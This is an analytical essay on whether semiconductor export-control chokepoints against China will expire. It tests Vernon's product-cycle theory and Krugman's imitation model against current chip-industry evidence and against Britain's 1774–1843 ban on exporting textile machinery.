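# Do semiconductor chokepoints expire as chipmaking spreads? The product-cycle theory and the historical record

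## The claim, and the chip supply chain it concerns

Semiconductor chips are the processors and memories inside computers, phones, cars and weapons. The most advanced ones depend on a few firms, mostly in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Some steps in production are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that a government with power over them can deny the product to others. Since October 2022 the United States, later joined by several allies, has used chokepoints to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China. Analysts disagree about how long this power will last. One reason to doubt it will last is economist Raymond Vernon's product-cycle theory, which holds that production of a new good moves abroad as the good becomes standardised.

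*The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), by Ansgar Baums for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, contains the strongest version of the doubt that chokepoints last. Baums reports that managers in the industry regard chipmaking as mostly applied science, with more than one way to reach a given result, so no "secret sauce" protects a firm for long. Baums argues that restrictions make a chokepoint end sooner because they give customers a reason to replace what they can no longer count on buying. China had put roughly $20 billion into a national chip fund after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, with unimpressive results, because Chinese technology companies could buy better and cheaper chips abroad. The controls took that choice away. Much of Baums's evidence is the opinion of managers whose firms lose sales under the controls, and it covers only the first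 sixteen months of the 2022 rules.

A milder version comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner (2026) had already told a House subcommittee in April that constraining competitors would not be enough without investment at home. In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell wrote that any short-term advantage "may be just that". They point to Chinese-made chipmaking equipment, which had 10 to 15 per cent of China's market before the controls tightened and 35 per cent in 2025. Lost sales in China also reduce the revenue that American firms need for the next generation of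 technology, which CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* treats as a serious danger over time.

Replying to Macchiavelli in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, two other CSIS analysts, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, dispute the claim. They argue that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls, that China's progress should be compared with how fast it would have advanced without them, and that the controls have bought time. A Chinese roadmap from September 2015, cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, supports the first point, since it already aimed to replace imports in key industries by 2025.

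### Three statements in one

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three statements that can be true or false separately:

1. The ability to make a given chip or machine spreads to other countries.
2. The frontier gap shrinks. That is, followers come closer, in years or generations, to the leader's current best.
3. Control loses its strategic value, because denying the product no longer changes much about what the target can do.

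The first statement does not imply the second. If a follower masters every generation of chip exactly five years after the leader, every generation spreads, but the follower stays five years behind. China's position in 2026 shows why the two statements need separate evidence. The CSIS paper puts China's share of world capacity for older kinds of chip at about half, but it also finds that controls on equipment have effectively held Chinese production to the 7-nanometre (nm) generation. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leader, earned its first revenue from 2 nm chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. China's output of older chips does not show whether its gap with TSMC is growing or closing.

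Control can still be useful as the gap shrinks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much more compute (processing capacity for training and running AI models) the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. If China succeeds in expanding its own chip production, the American advantage falls by 2030 under both. It drops from a peak of 7:1 to 3:1 if Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing through American cloud companies, and from 12:1 to 5:1 if Washington enforces its controls strictly. Strict enforcement therefore leaves the United States with a larger advantage in these scenarios, though the ratios measure the quantity of compute, not years of technical lead.

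The third statement can also be true while the second is false, if a follower can escape control without catching up. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that controls matter only while the United States and its allies have chip technology that China wants and needs. They write that Chinese workarounds may be less efficient and less profitable, but that "nearly as good" products could still meet Chinese needs and fund further investment.

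### From design to packaging

A chip begins as a design, a plan of how billions of tiny switches connect. American firms, including Nvidia and AMD, lead in this work, and Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the United States' share of chip design worldwide at 51 per cent.

Chip designers use electronic design automation software and ready-made blocks of circuitry that they license from other firms. The American share of the two combined is 68 per cent. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, have about three quarters of the software market, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online handbook with no named author. The software firms and chipmakers develop together the rule kits that fit a design to a particular manufacturing process, so a rival software firm needs chipmakers' cooperation as well as good code.

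The next stage of the supply chain is manufacturing equipment, the machines that deposit thin films on a disc of silicon called a wafer, etch material away and print the circuit pattern. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) describes the printing step, lithography, as passing light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive layer. Most lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the most advanced versions. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. According to Evertiq, the United States accounts for 47 per cent of all chipmaking equipment, Japan for 26 per cent and the European Union for 18 per cent.

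Factories also need materials, such as blank wafers, gases and photoresist, which is the light-sensitive layer. A country with a modest share of materials overall may control one that chipmakers cannot do without. Evertiq puts Japan's share of materials at only 12 per cent and South Korea's at 18, but *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), from the anonymous website closelooknet, puts Japanese firms' share of photoresist at more than 90 per cent. The website's numbers are rough at best.

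Fabrication turns the wafer into working chips. Some companies manufacture chips they have designed themselves, while foundries manufacture chips designed by their customers. TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC had 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

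These shares combine chips made with old and new processes. The industry groups processes into generations called nodes, with names such as 28 nm or 5 nm. The number once referred to a physical dimension but no longer measures any one feature. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more switches into the same area. The leading edge is the newest one or two nodes in volume production, which in late 2026 are 3 nm and 2 nm. For logic chips, mature nodes are those of 28 nm and above. They are still in use, and Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* lists sensors, power chips and microcontrollers for cars, household electronics and medical devices among their products. A follower can evidently do good business far behind the leading edge. SMIC's revenue, for example, grew by 20 per cent in one quarter of 2026, which 金融界 attributes to early stocking by makers of computers and consumer goods,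 demand for supporting chips for AI servers and a shortage of memory.

To have a process is not yet to have an economical one. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it enters directly into cost:

cost per working chip = cost of the processed wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

At equal wafer costs, a factory with a yield of 40 per cent pays twice as much for each working chip as one with a yield of 80 per cent. A firm that announces a chip at a new node has shown that it can make the chip, but not how many it can make or at what price. A government that wants to equip an army or a data centre needs to know both.

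Memory chips, which store data, come from a largely separate group of manufacturers. South Korean and American firms have a near monopoly on computers' working memory, according to the 2025 CSIS paper. AI processors need a stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung account for about 88 per cent of it, according to closelooknet.

Packaging is the last step. Workers and machines cut the wafer into chips, test them, and mount them in a casing with electrical connections. This has become demanding for AI processors because the processor and its memory must sit side by side on a common base. According to closelooknet, about three quarters of this advanced packaging is done in Taiwan. By Evertiq's figures, the United States has 3 per cent of all assembly, testing and packaging, and 10 per cent of fabrication. American power over the chain therefore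 rests mainly on design, software and equipment, and the United States needs the cooperation of others for much of the rest.

### What makes a step a chokepoint

Baums rightly complains that the word "chokepoint" has no clear definition, and that some experts use it interchangeably with "leading position". In *Technological Chokepoints*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) assess a country's exposure by how concentrated supply is, whether substitutes exist, how much switching costs, and how long replacement takes. They score the technology's importance separately, because a country can depend heavily on something whose loss it could bear. On these criteria, a chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that has few suppliers and poor substitutes, matters a great deal to its users, and would take a long time to rebuild elsewhere.

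By this standard, TSMC's 72.5 per cent share of total revenue is weaker evidence of a chokepoint than it seems, because it includes mature-node chips, which buyers can also get from SMIC or from UMC, another Taiwanese foundry. The chokepoint is in 3 nm processors, for which buyers have almost no alternative to TSMC.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, reach a similar test from the theory of economic statecraft. An asset is "dependency-strategic" when its supply is open to a cutoff and the user has few substitutes for something essential. Their example is nitrate in the First World War, when a British blockade kept Chilean supplies from Germany's explosives makers. They offer a rough formula for the strategic level of any asset:

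strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Externality refers to the costs and benefits that firms or individual military services ignore when they act alone. Nationalization is the degree to which nations are rivals for those effects. Basic medical research scores low on it because its benefits pass easily to other countries. Since the terms are multiplied together, a technology can stay as important as ever and still lose strategic value once its benefits spread to rivals. Ding and Dafoe stress that strategic value is not intrinsic to a good, and they give approximate dates for their examples, 1914–1918 for nitrate and 1980 to the present for integrated circuits. The claim about chips concerns when the period for integrated circuits ends.

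### How a government uses one

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, gave the best-known account of how commercial networks become instruments of coercion. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to connect to whoever is already best connected, so trade and communication come to pass through a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to give it orders, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States can do both in financial messaging, provided its allies agree. It can also watch what passes through the internet, but it lacks the institutions to cut other states off.

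Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, earlier theorists of interdependence, expected lopsided networks to even out. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves over the short to medium term, but allow that networks may change in the longer run. This leaves the question open for chips, especially since their detailed cases are financial messaging and the internet. They mention supply chains only as a likely further example and exclude commodities with many suppliers. A bank uses a messaging service largely because other banks do. Chipmakers face less of that pressure, and a leading foundry or toolmaker owes its advantage more to scale and accumulated experience, which a determined state can try to buy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) adds a political difficulty: export control regimes tend to grow over time, which weakens enforcement and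 tempts partners to defect.

The usual legal instrument is the export control, which requires a government licence before a listed item may go to a given destination or user. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) distinguishes controls by item, end user, end use and service. An item control covers a type of machine, for example, and an end-user control covers a named company such as Huawei. An end-use control depends on the purpose of the purchase, and a service control can stop a country's own citizens from helping a foreign factory.

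American law also reaches goods made abroad. Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition* that the October 2022 rules did this through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A covered product that a foreign factory makes with American technology needs an American licence even if it never enters the United States. A Taiwanese foundry with American tools and software therefore has to consider these rules when it sells to a Chinese customer, and it has good reason to obey because it will want more of both later. Where this is not enough, the United States asks the other government to act under its own law. Macchiavelli describes how American lobbying led the Dutch government to stop ASML's sales of advanced machines to China.

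Export controls are easier to enforce on chipmaking machines than on chips. The 2025 CSIS paper notes that the machines are heavy, sell in small numbers and are hard to transport, install and maintain, while chips are tiny and made by the million. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to have TSMC make 2 million pieces of silicon for its AI processors before TSMC discovered the deception and stopped production. Smugglers have also moved finished processors through third countries. Leaks on this scale are serious, but the controls still have some effect. According to Girishankar and Borman, Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled leading-edge chips.

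## The product-cycle theory and what it predicts about control

The idea that a technical lead wears out is much older than the chip controls. Vernon (1966), in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle*, gave it the form that most later writers use. Vernon wanted to explain why American companies manufactured so much abroad, and why the United States came to import goods it had been the first to make. The article is about ordinary commerce and does not consider embargoes or rival powers, which matters when analysts apply it to them.

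### From new product to import

Vernon assumes that firms in all advanced countries have equal access to scientific knowledge. They differ in how soon they notice that a product based on it would sell, and people notice opportunities near home first. In the 1960s Americans had about twice the average income of Western Europeans, and American labour was unusually expensive. American firms were therefore the first to see a market for goods that suit rich households or save labour. Vernon's examples include the sewing machine, the fork-lift truck and the drip-dry shirt, which he traces to the high cost of laundresses.

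Vernon thinks American firms that invent a product at home rarely start by manufacturing it wherever costs are lowest, because the design is still unsettled. Cars, for example, came in a great variety before 1910. A firm that may soon change its parts cares more about having many kinds of supplier nearby than about having the cheapest. Early customers also have no close substitute, so they are not very sensitive to price, and a small cost saving matters little to the producer. The firm also needs quick contact with customers, suppliers and even competitors while nobody knows how large the market will be or which features will sell.

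As demand grows, the design settles. The firm can now commit itself to one process and one set of machines, produce on a large scale, and predict its costs well enough to compare one site with another. Meanwhile foreigners have begun to buy the product. The firm will go on exporting to them as long as

marginal cost at home + transport < average cost in a new foreign factory

This comparison favours the home factory for a long time, because that factory already exists. Making one more unit there costs only labour and materials, whereas sales from a new factory also have to cover the cost of building it. The comparison starts to favour a foreign factory when foreign demand is large enough to keep an efficient plant busy.

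In Vernon's account, firms do not watch this balance closely. From studies of how companies decide to invest abroad, he concludes that "threat in general is a more reliable stimulus to action than opportunity". Businesses in the importing country see profits they are missing, and their government looks for ways to replace imports. The exporter then builds a plant there to avoid losing the market. Other American producers follow, partly because they cannot estimate a competitor's costs in an unfamiliar country and fear that its cheap goods will reach the United States. Those goods may well arrive, because once the foreign plant is as large as the American one, wages are the main remaining difference in cost, and the plant can supply third countries and eventually the American market.

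Vernon calls the last step, in which production moves to poor countries, a "bold projection", and expects it only for certain goods. These goods take a lot of labour to make but depend little on the surrounding economy for things like skilled repairmen, reliable power or materials of exacting quality. Buyers choose them mainly on price and can order them from a distance by a standard description. They can be stored without going out of date and are valuable enough to justify the cost of freight. Vernon's examples are textiles, crude steel, simple fertilisers and newsprint. He had seen something similar inside the United States, where makers of standard tubes and resistors moved to the low-wage South while makers of custom-built electronics mostly stayed put.

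Chips fit this description only partly. They are light and valuable, so freight is no obstacle. But a leading-edge processor goes out of date within a few years, and its factory needs the technicians, power supply and pure materials that Vernon thought poor countries lacked. By his criteria, simple mature-node chips should move to cheaper countries long before leading-edge ones do.

In Vernon's middle stage, production moves abroad mostly because the inventing country's own companies build subsidiaries there. A subsidiary answers to its parent, and the parent answers to its government, so production can leave the United States while American power over it remains. The United States has similar power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because American licensing rules reach them through their tools and software. Movement of production is evidence that control is ending only when an independent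 firm, outside the reach of the leading country's law, learns to make the product.

### Vernon's limits and his retreat

Vernon wrote that his hypothesis covered only products for people with high incomes and products that save labour, not industrial innovation in general. Germany, for instance, may have led in plastics because it was short of raw materials. He also expected American aircraft makers to choose their sites partly for military security. Integrated circuits fall partly outside these limits because American missile and space programmes were their first large buyers. The evidence for the hypothesis was also thin. Office machines had repeatedly gone from American invention to export to import, and electronics fitted the pattern where figures existed, but Vernon acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the hypothesis rigorously.

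In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Vernon described a related loss of power, the "obsolescing bargain". A mining company considering an investment in a poor country can ask for generous terms, because the government needs its capital and expertise. Once the mine is running, the company cannot take it away, and local engineers learn how to operate it. The government can then raise taxes or seize the mine. People who expect chokepoints to expire reason similarly that a supplier's power lasts only until the customer has learned enough. The comparison is weaker for a supplier that returns every few years with a better machine, because it has something new to withhold.

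In 1979 Vernon gave up much of his original hypothesis, arguing in *Гипотеза продуктового цикла в новом международном окружении* (the title of the Russian translation) that two changes had weakened it. First, large firms now had networks of subsidiaries and knew foreign markets well. Among 180 American companies, the chance that a product line would reach Canada before Asia fell from 79 per cent before 1946 to 59 per cent after 1960, and the delay between introducing a product in the United States and first making it abroad was shrinking fast. Second, the rich countries had become more alike. German and French incomes per head rose from less than a third of the American level in 1949 to close to it by the end of the 1970s, while Japan's rose from 6 per cent to almost 70 per cent. American firms therefore no longer had an unusual home market to learn from.

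The shorter delays support the view that leads are disappearing faster. But Vernon also observed in the article that some firms sell one standard product to the whole world, such as an IBM computer or a Boeing airliner. They keep the core of their research near headquarters and spread specialised plants that supply one another across rich and poor countries. He thought this pattern did not fit the product cycle, but it is close to how the chip industry works, where design, lithography machines, photoresist and fabrication each have their own centre. In such a chain, one country may keep a single step for decades, and production as a whole never moves to another country.

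### Krugman's model

A more exact version of the theory starts from the imitation lag, the time between when the leader first makes a product and when a follower does. Michael Posner introduced the term in *International Trade and Technical Change* (1961). Foreign firms need time to recognise a new product as a threat, and then to learn how to make it. A country with a steady stream of new products can keep exporting during these delays, even though it eventually loses its lead in each one. According to Vernon, Posner used the idea to explain, for example, why Britain and Germany sold machine tools to each other.

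Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, turned the product cycle into a small mathematical model. It has two regions, a leader that invents and a follower that copies. Let n be the number of products in existence, n_N the number that only the leader can make, and n_S the number that the follower can make too. Each year the leader adds new products equal to a fraction i of n, and the follower learns to make a fraction t of n_N:

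yearly change in n = i·n

yearly change in n_N = i·n − t·n_N

What matters for the leader's position is its share of exclusive products, s = n_N/n. *The Krugman model with product innovation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Verona, derives how this share moves. It rises with n_N and falls as n grows, so that

yearly change in s = (i·n − t·n_N)/n − i·s = i − (i + t)·s

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

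s = i/(i + t)

The share falls when it is above this value, because the right-hand side is then negative, and rises when it is below. It therefore settles at this value wherever it starts.

Suppose the number of products grows by 10 per cent a year and the follower copies 5 per cent of the exclusive ones. A product then stays exclusive for 1/0.05 = 20 years on average, and the share of products that only the leader can make settles at 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. If there are 300 products, 200 of them exclusive, then in one year the leader adds 30 and the follower copies 10. That leaves 220 exclusive products out of 330, still two thirds. After 20 years the follower will be able to make more than 60 per cent of the original 200, but the leader's exclusive share will still be two thirds because the leader keeps adding new products.

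If t doubles to 10 per cent, the average exclusive life falls to 10 years and the share settles at one half. The change takes time. After the first year the leader still has 210 exclusive products out of 330, or 64 per cent. Halving the rate of innovation would lower the share to one half as well, while doubling both rates would leave it where it was:

| Innovation (i) | Imitation (t) | Average exclusive life | Leader's final share of exclusive products |
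|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20 years | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 years | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 20 years | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 10 years | 67% |
| 0% | 5% | 20 years | falls towards 0% |

A fixed list of controlled goods holds up much worse than the share. Suppose a government lists its 200 exclusive products and never revises the list. With t at 5 per cent, the follower can make half of them after about 14 years, or about seven with t at 10 per cent. The model thus predicts that the products a government can control will change, so a government that wants to keep its power has to keep revising the list. The leader's overall position weakens only if imitation speeds up or innovation slows down. News that a follower has made a particular chip does not establish either, because one would also need to know whether it took less time than the previous chip.

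Krugman's own interest was in wages. The leader's workers earn more because nobody else can make some of what they make. If L_N and L_S are the two workforces, and σ (a number above 1) measures how readily buyers replace one product with another, the wage ratio is

w_N/w_S = [(n_N/n_S) × (L_S/L_N)]^(1/σ)

In the long run, n_N/n_S equals i/t. With equal workforces, σ = 2 and the rates of the first example, the leader's workers earn √2 times as much as the follower's, or about 41 per cent more. Doubling t makes wages equal, although the leader is still the only maker of half of all products. How much the leader has lost therefore depends on whether one counts products or income.

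The model leaves out several things that matter for chips. It treats all products as equally important. It also assumes that every exclusive product is equally likely to be copied in the next year, regardless of its age, and so omits standardisation, the mechanism Vernon cared about most. Finally, it takes i and t as given, although export controls are meant to change t.

### What could change the two rates

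The political scientist Robert Gilpin used the product cycle to explain why leading powers decline. In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975) and *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that a dominant economy spreads its techniques abroad through trade and investment until newer industrial countries with lower costs can compete with it. Britain had declined this way before 1914, and Gilpin thought the United States might follow unless it renewed its industries at home. He also thought that a mature power spends more of its income on consumption and defence and less on investment. In Krugman's terms, Gilpin expected the rate of technology transfer (t) to rise and the rate of innovation (i) to fall, and a leader facing both would lose its position.

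Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) offer an economic reason for the leader's slowdown. They note that the top position does change hands. Dutch output per head was about 50 percent higher than British output per head in 1700, but Britain was ahead by 1820, and by 1950 the United States was far ahead of both. The leader's firms are highly practised in the existing technology, so a radically different one looks worse to them at first, and they don't switch. Firms in a poorer country pay lower wages and have less experience to give up, so they adopt the new technology, and they overtake the leader if the new technology turns out to have more room for improvement. The lead can therefore end even if the old technology never spreads, a possibility that an analyst would miss by asking only when China will master the current leader's methods.

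In *Endogenous Product Cycles*, Grossman and Helpman (1989) let firms decide how much to innovate and imitate. Firms in the leading country develop a product when the profits they expect before someone copies it cover the cost of development. Firms in the follower country copy a product when the expected profits cover the cost of reverse engineering. Faster copying can increase innovation in this model because it moves production out of the leading country, which frees workers there for research, and leaves larger sales for each product that is still exclusive. When the follower's wages are far below the leader's, a subsidy for imitation raises the rates of both innovation and imitation, and still increases the follower's share of products. Tariffs change neither rate, though Grossman and Helpman add that this result would not hold if each country had a second production sector.

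This may not carry over to chips, because the model assumes a perfect capital market, in which a firm with a promising idea can always raise money for it. CSIS's worry about lost Chinese revenue therefore cannot arise in the model. If chip companies depend on current revenue to pay for research, losing a market, whether to an imitator or to an export control, can lower the rate of innovation, i.

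### Quality ladders and the frontier gap

In *Endogenous Product Cycles*, a product that moves to the follower stays there for good. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Quality Ladders and Product Cycles*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1991, dropped this feature because it was unrealistic. Their example is the personal computer. Machines with Intel's 80286 processor had displaced those with the older 8088, and machines with the 80386 were displacing them in turn, while firms in Taiwan and South Korea sold cheap copies. In the model every product can improve without limit, one step at a time. A firm in the follower country that copies the best version can undercut the original maker and take the market. The original maker can win it back with a better version, but this pays only if

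value of the new version ÷ value of the old > leader's unit cost ÷ follower's unit cost

If buyers will pay 50% more for the new version, the leader can recover the market as long as its costs are less than 50% higher than the follower's. Production therefore moves back and forth between the two countries. A leader that releases new versions as regularly as before can still lose the market if each one improves less on the last, a danger that a count of generations would not reveal.

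Subsidies for copying abroad speed up innovation in the leading country if only the firm that made the last improvement can make the next one at reasonable cost, but slow it down if other firms at home can challenge that firm. Neither case describes the chip industry well. In the case with a single innovator, the firm does no research until someone has copied its product, whereas TSMC moved from 3 nm to 2 nm without waiting for a Chinese firm to make 3 nm chips. Chinese subsidies could therefore speed up or slow down American and allied innovation, and one cannot infer the effect from the size of the subsidy.

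The difference between the spread of a product and the frontier gap is clearest in another model by Krugman, from 1986, which Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Technological Determinants of Trade*, describe. Every country uses the best methods available, but with a delay, and the follower's delay is longer. The labour needed to make a product falls at a rate g, which is high for sophisticated products and low for simple ones. At any moment,

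follower's labour per unit ÷ leader's labour per unit = e^(g × gap in years)

The equation for the leader's advantage has no time term, so the advantage stays constant even though the follower eventually learns every method. The follower exports simple products and the leader exports sophisticated ones for as long as the gap lasts.

The formula also shows that the follower's disadvantage from a given gap depends on how fast the product improves. With a gap of five years, the follower needs about 11 per cent more labour for a product that improves by 2 per cent a year, which lower wages can easily offset, but 2.7 times as much for one that improves by 20 per cent a year. If progress in chips slowed, a five-year gap would put China at less of a disadvantage than it does now, and denial would be less valuable even if China had come no closer to the leader. Faster progress would have the reverse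 effect. Forecasts of when China will reach a given node don't account for how the pace of progress changes the effect of a gap.

### Whether imitation is getting harder

In the product-cycle models, imitation takes time and money. Scholars of military power have asked whether it now takes more of both than it used to. Many scholars of international relations believed that a rising state has an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that it can use the leader's research to catch up cheaply. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this was once largely true but no longer is. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build them is in the routines of experienced organisations and can't be learned from plans or stolen files. An imitator has to develop its own laboratories, suppliers and skills, so it no longer saves much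 by coming second.

Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage, China was still struggling to build a fighter to rival American stealth aircraft. They conclude that growing complexity has more than offset easier communication. In Krugman's model, this would mean that t, the rate of technology transfer, falls over time and the leader's share of exclusive products grows.

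Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the article in *Correspondence* (2019), published in *International Security*, where the article had also appeared. The political scientist Robert Farley objected to the method of its central comparison, and the Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Two cases a century apart are indeed limited evidence for a trend that is supposed to cover 150 years. Germany in 1906 was also a leading industrial country, whereas China began its stealth programme from far behind, so some of the contrast may be due to differences between the imitating countries rather than between the weapons.

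The argument is plausible for chips, since a modern chip factory surely depends on organisational experience that is hard to copy. But it is incomplete, because Gilli and Gilli measure success by matching the state of the art. A fighter jet has to come close to the state of the art, whereas somewhat inferior chips may be enough for China, as CSIS argues.

### Whether denial speeds up imitation

Baums and others argue that the controls themselves end chokepoints. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues accept a version of this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though the paper is about how governments could use computing power to regulate AI. They warn that cutting off supply is a blunt instrument. In the short term, it encourages smuggling and the use of cloud services. In the longer term, it encourages Chinese buyers to make do with larger numbers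 of weaker chips and gives China a stronger economic incentive to build a supply chain without the United States. Vernon would probably have agreed, since he thought threats spur action.

In *Endogenous Product Cycles*, a firm copies a product when the expected profit exceeds the cost of learning to make it. A ban that removes Nvidia from the Chinese market raises that expected profit for Chinese firms, because even a mediocre Chinese processor then sells. Its maker can spend the proceeds on improving it.

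Denial can also raise the cost of learning, however. A firm that cannot buy the best machines has none to use, study or take apart, and it loses the help of the supplier's engineers. The net effect on t depends on what exactly a government denies:

- If it bans chips but allows the sale of chipmaking machines, it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and leaves their costs of learning much as they were. Imitation should speed up.
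- If it bans machines but allows the sale of chips, Chinese chipmakers face higher costs and still have to compete with foreign chips. Their progress should slow, although Chinese toolmakers gain a protected market of their own. The price of this policy is that China gets the computing power.
- If it bans both, profit and cost rise together, and the theory does not say which effect is larger.

The United States and its allies have mostly followed the last of these policies since 2022, with gaps. But the Chinese government does not invest only for profit. If it would have paid for imitation anyway, the controls add less to the incentive to imitate than the theory suggests, though they still make imitation more expensive.

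*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a game-theoretic model by Jiho Yoon and colleagues, *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026), in which controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation. This fits the reasoning above, since a government that keeps tightening controls eventually adds more to the incentive than to the difficulty. A model of this kind can show that such a point exists, but finding where it lies for chips requires evidence. Ansari also estimates that the concentration of chip manufacturing will give governments leverage over AI hardware until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are one computer engineer's judgement, based on the growth of Chinese chipmaking and improvements in training AI models on scattered computers, and are not derived from a rate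 of imitation.

### Chokepoints in standardised products

Vernon's theory explains why production moves to cheaper countries, but it is compatible with all production moving to a single country. People who use the theory to argue that control expires usually assume that a standardised product will have many makers, which Vernon did not show. In some industries standardisation encourages concentration, because it allows mass production and because buyers who choose on price alone will all go to the cheapest supplier. The inventing country may then end up depending on a foreign producer for something it once made itself. The usual example is rare earths, which China came to dominate after the United States had led in mining them.

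Learning by doing, the fall in cost that comes with cumulative output, can make such a position last. In Grossman and Helpman's analysis, whether it does depends on how far the learning spreads. If each country learns only from its own factories, the country that makes most of a product gets steadily better at it and keeps its advantage, while the others fall further behind. If producers everywhere learn from experience anywhere, costs fall equally in all countries and no country's advantage grows. The lead in memory chips has passed between countries several times, which suggests that experience does cross borders in at least part of the semiconductor industry.

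This kind of lock-in also has limits. Grossman and Helpman, citing the economist Alwyn Young, note that repeating the same work does not raise productivity forever. In an old product, the established producer's costs eventually stop falling, and a newcomer can in time match them. But the newcomer will try only if it expects a profit, and the established producer can deter it for many years by keeping its price low enough. If that producer's government then cuts off supply, the price abroad rises, and the newcomer has the same incentive to enter that American controls have given Chinese chipmakers.

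## Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, 1774–1843

Britain was the first country to mechanise cotton spinning. In the 1760s James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame with many spindles, and Richard Arkwright built the water frame, which drew out the fibres between rollers and ran on water power. Samuel Crompton's mule combined the two in 1779 and made finer, more even yarn. Parliament tried to keep these machines and the people who could build them in the country. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traced this effort through the papers of the Privy Council and the Board of Trade, customs records and parliamentary inquiries. He concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and that officials, despite great ingenuity, could not enforce it.

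### What the laws forbade

The oldest of the laws, from the 1690s, covered machines for making stockings. In 1718 Parliament acted against people who enticed skilled workers abroad. It passed a new act on textile equipment in 1774 and extended it in 1781 and 1782. According to Rosenbloom's *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (2025), these laws banned the export of machines, plans, drawings and models, and barred skilled craftsmen from emigrating. An act of 1786 added equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

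If someone swore that an artisan meant to go abroad, a magistrate could jail the artisan until he gave security that he would stay. Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament who wanted the law repealed, described this power in an 1824 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artizans Machinery Combination Laws*. Emigrants also had to take an oath at the customs house, and William Huskisson, President of the Board of Trade, said that the law "had led to nothing else but perjury". He thought it even kept some workers abroad, because those who had failed there feared the penalties if they came home.

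Parliament repealed the emigration ban in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machines, though it allowed the Privy Council to license exceptions. Huskisson's rule was to allow the export of heavy machines if much of their value was in the raw material, and to refuse newer ones whose value was in their design. By 1841, manufacturers could freely export steam engines and most tools. They needed a licence to export the machines that prepared fibres for spinning, and they could not legally export spinning machines.

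### How the machines got out

Exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If customs officers seized some of the pieces, the owner could buy them back for a nominal sum, because nobody else wanted them, and then export them. One man boasted that he had shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters", according to an 1841 debate in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*. Smugglers also loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to the anonymous blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, which discusses Jeremy's article.

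A committee of machine-makers put the cost of smuggling at 40 to 50 per cent of the value of bulky machinery, 10 to 25 per cent for small machinery, and 25 per cent on average for everything a cotton mill needed. Smuggling was also quick. Emerson Tennent, the member for Belfast, visited an institute in Berlin that displayed models or originals of every complex spinning machine in use in England. The staff told him they received the newest improvements as soon as these appeared in Britain.

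Tennent was more troubled by the legal export of "tools", which included planing machines up to thirty feet long and lathes that finished in hours an iron beam that had once taken weeks by hand. Foreign workshops used them to build the machines that Britain refused to sell. Tennent compared this to giving away the tree and refusing the fruit. The equivalent in the chip industry would be banning the sale of processors while exporting lithography machines.

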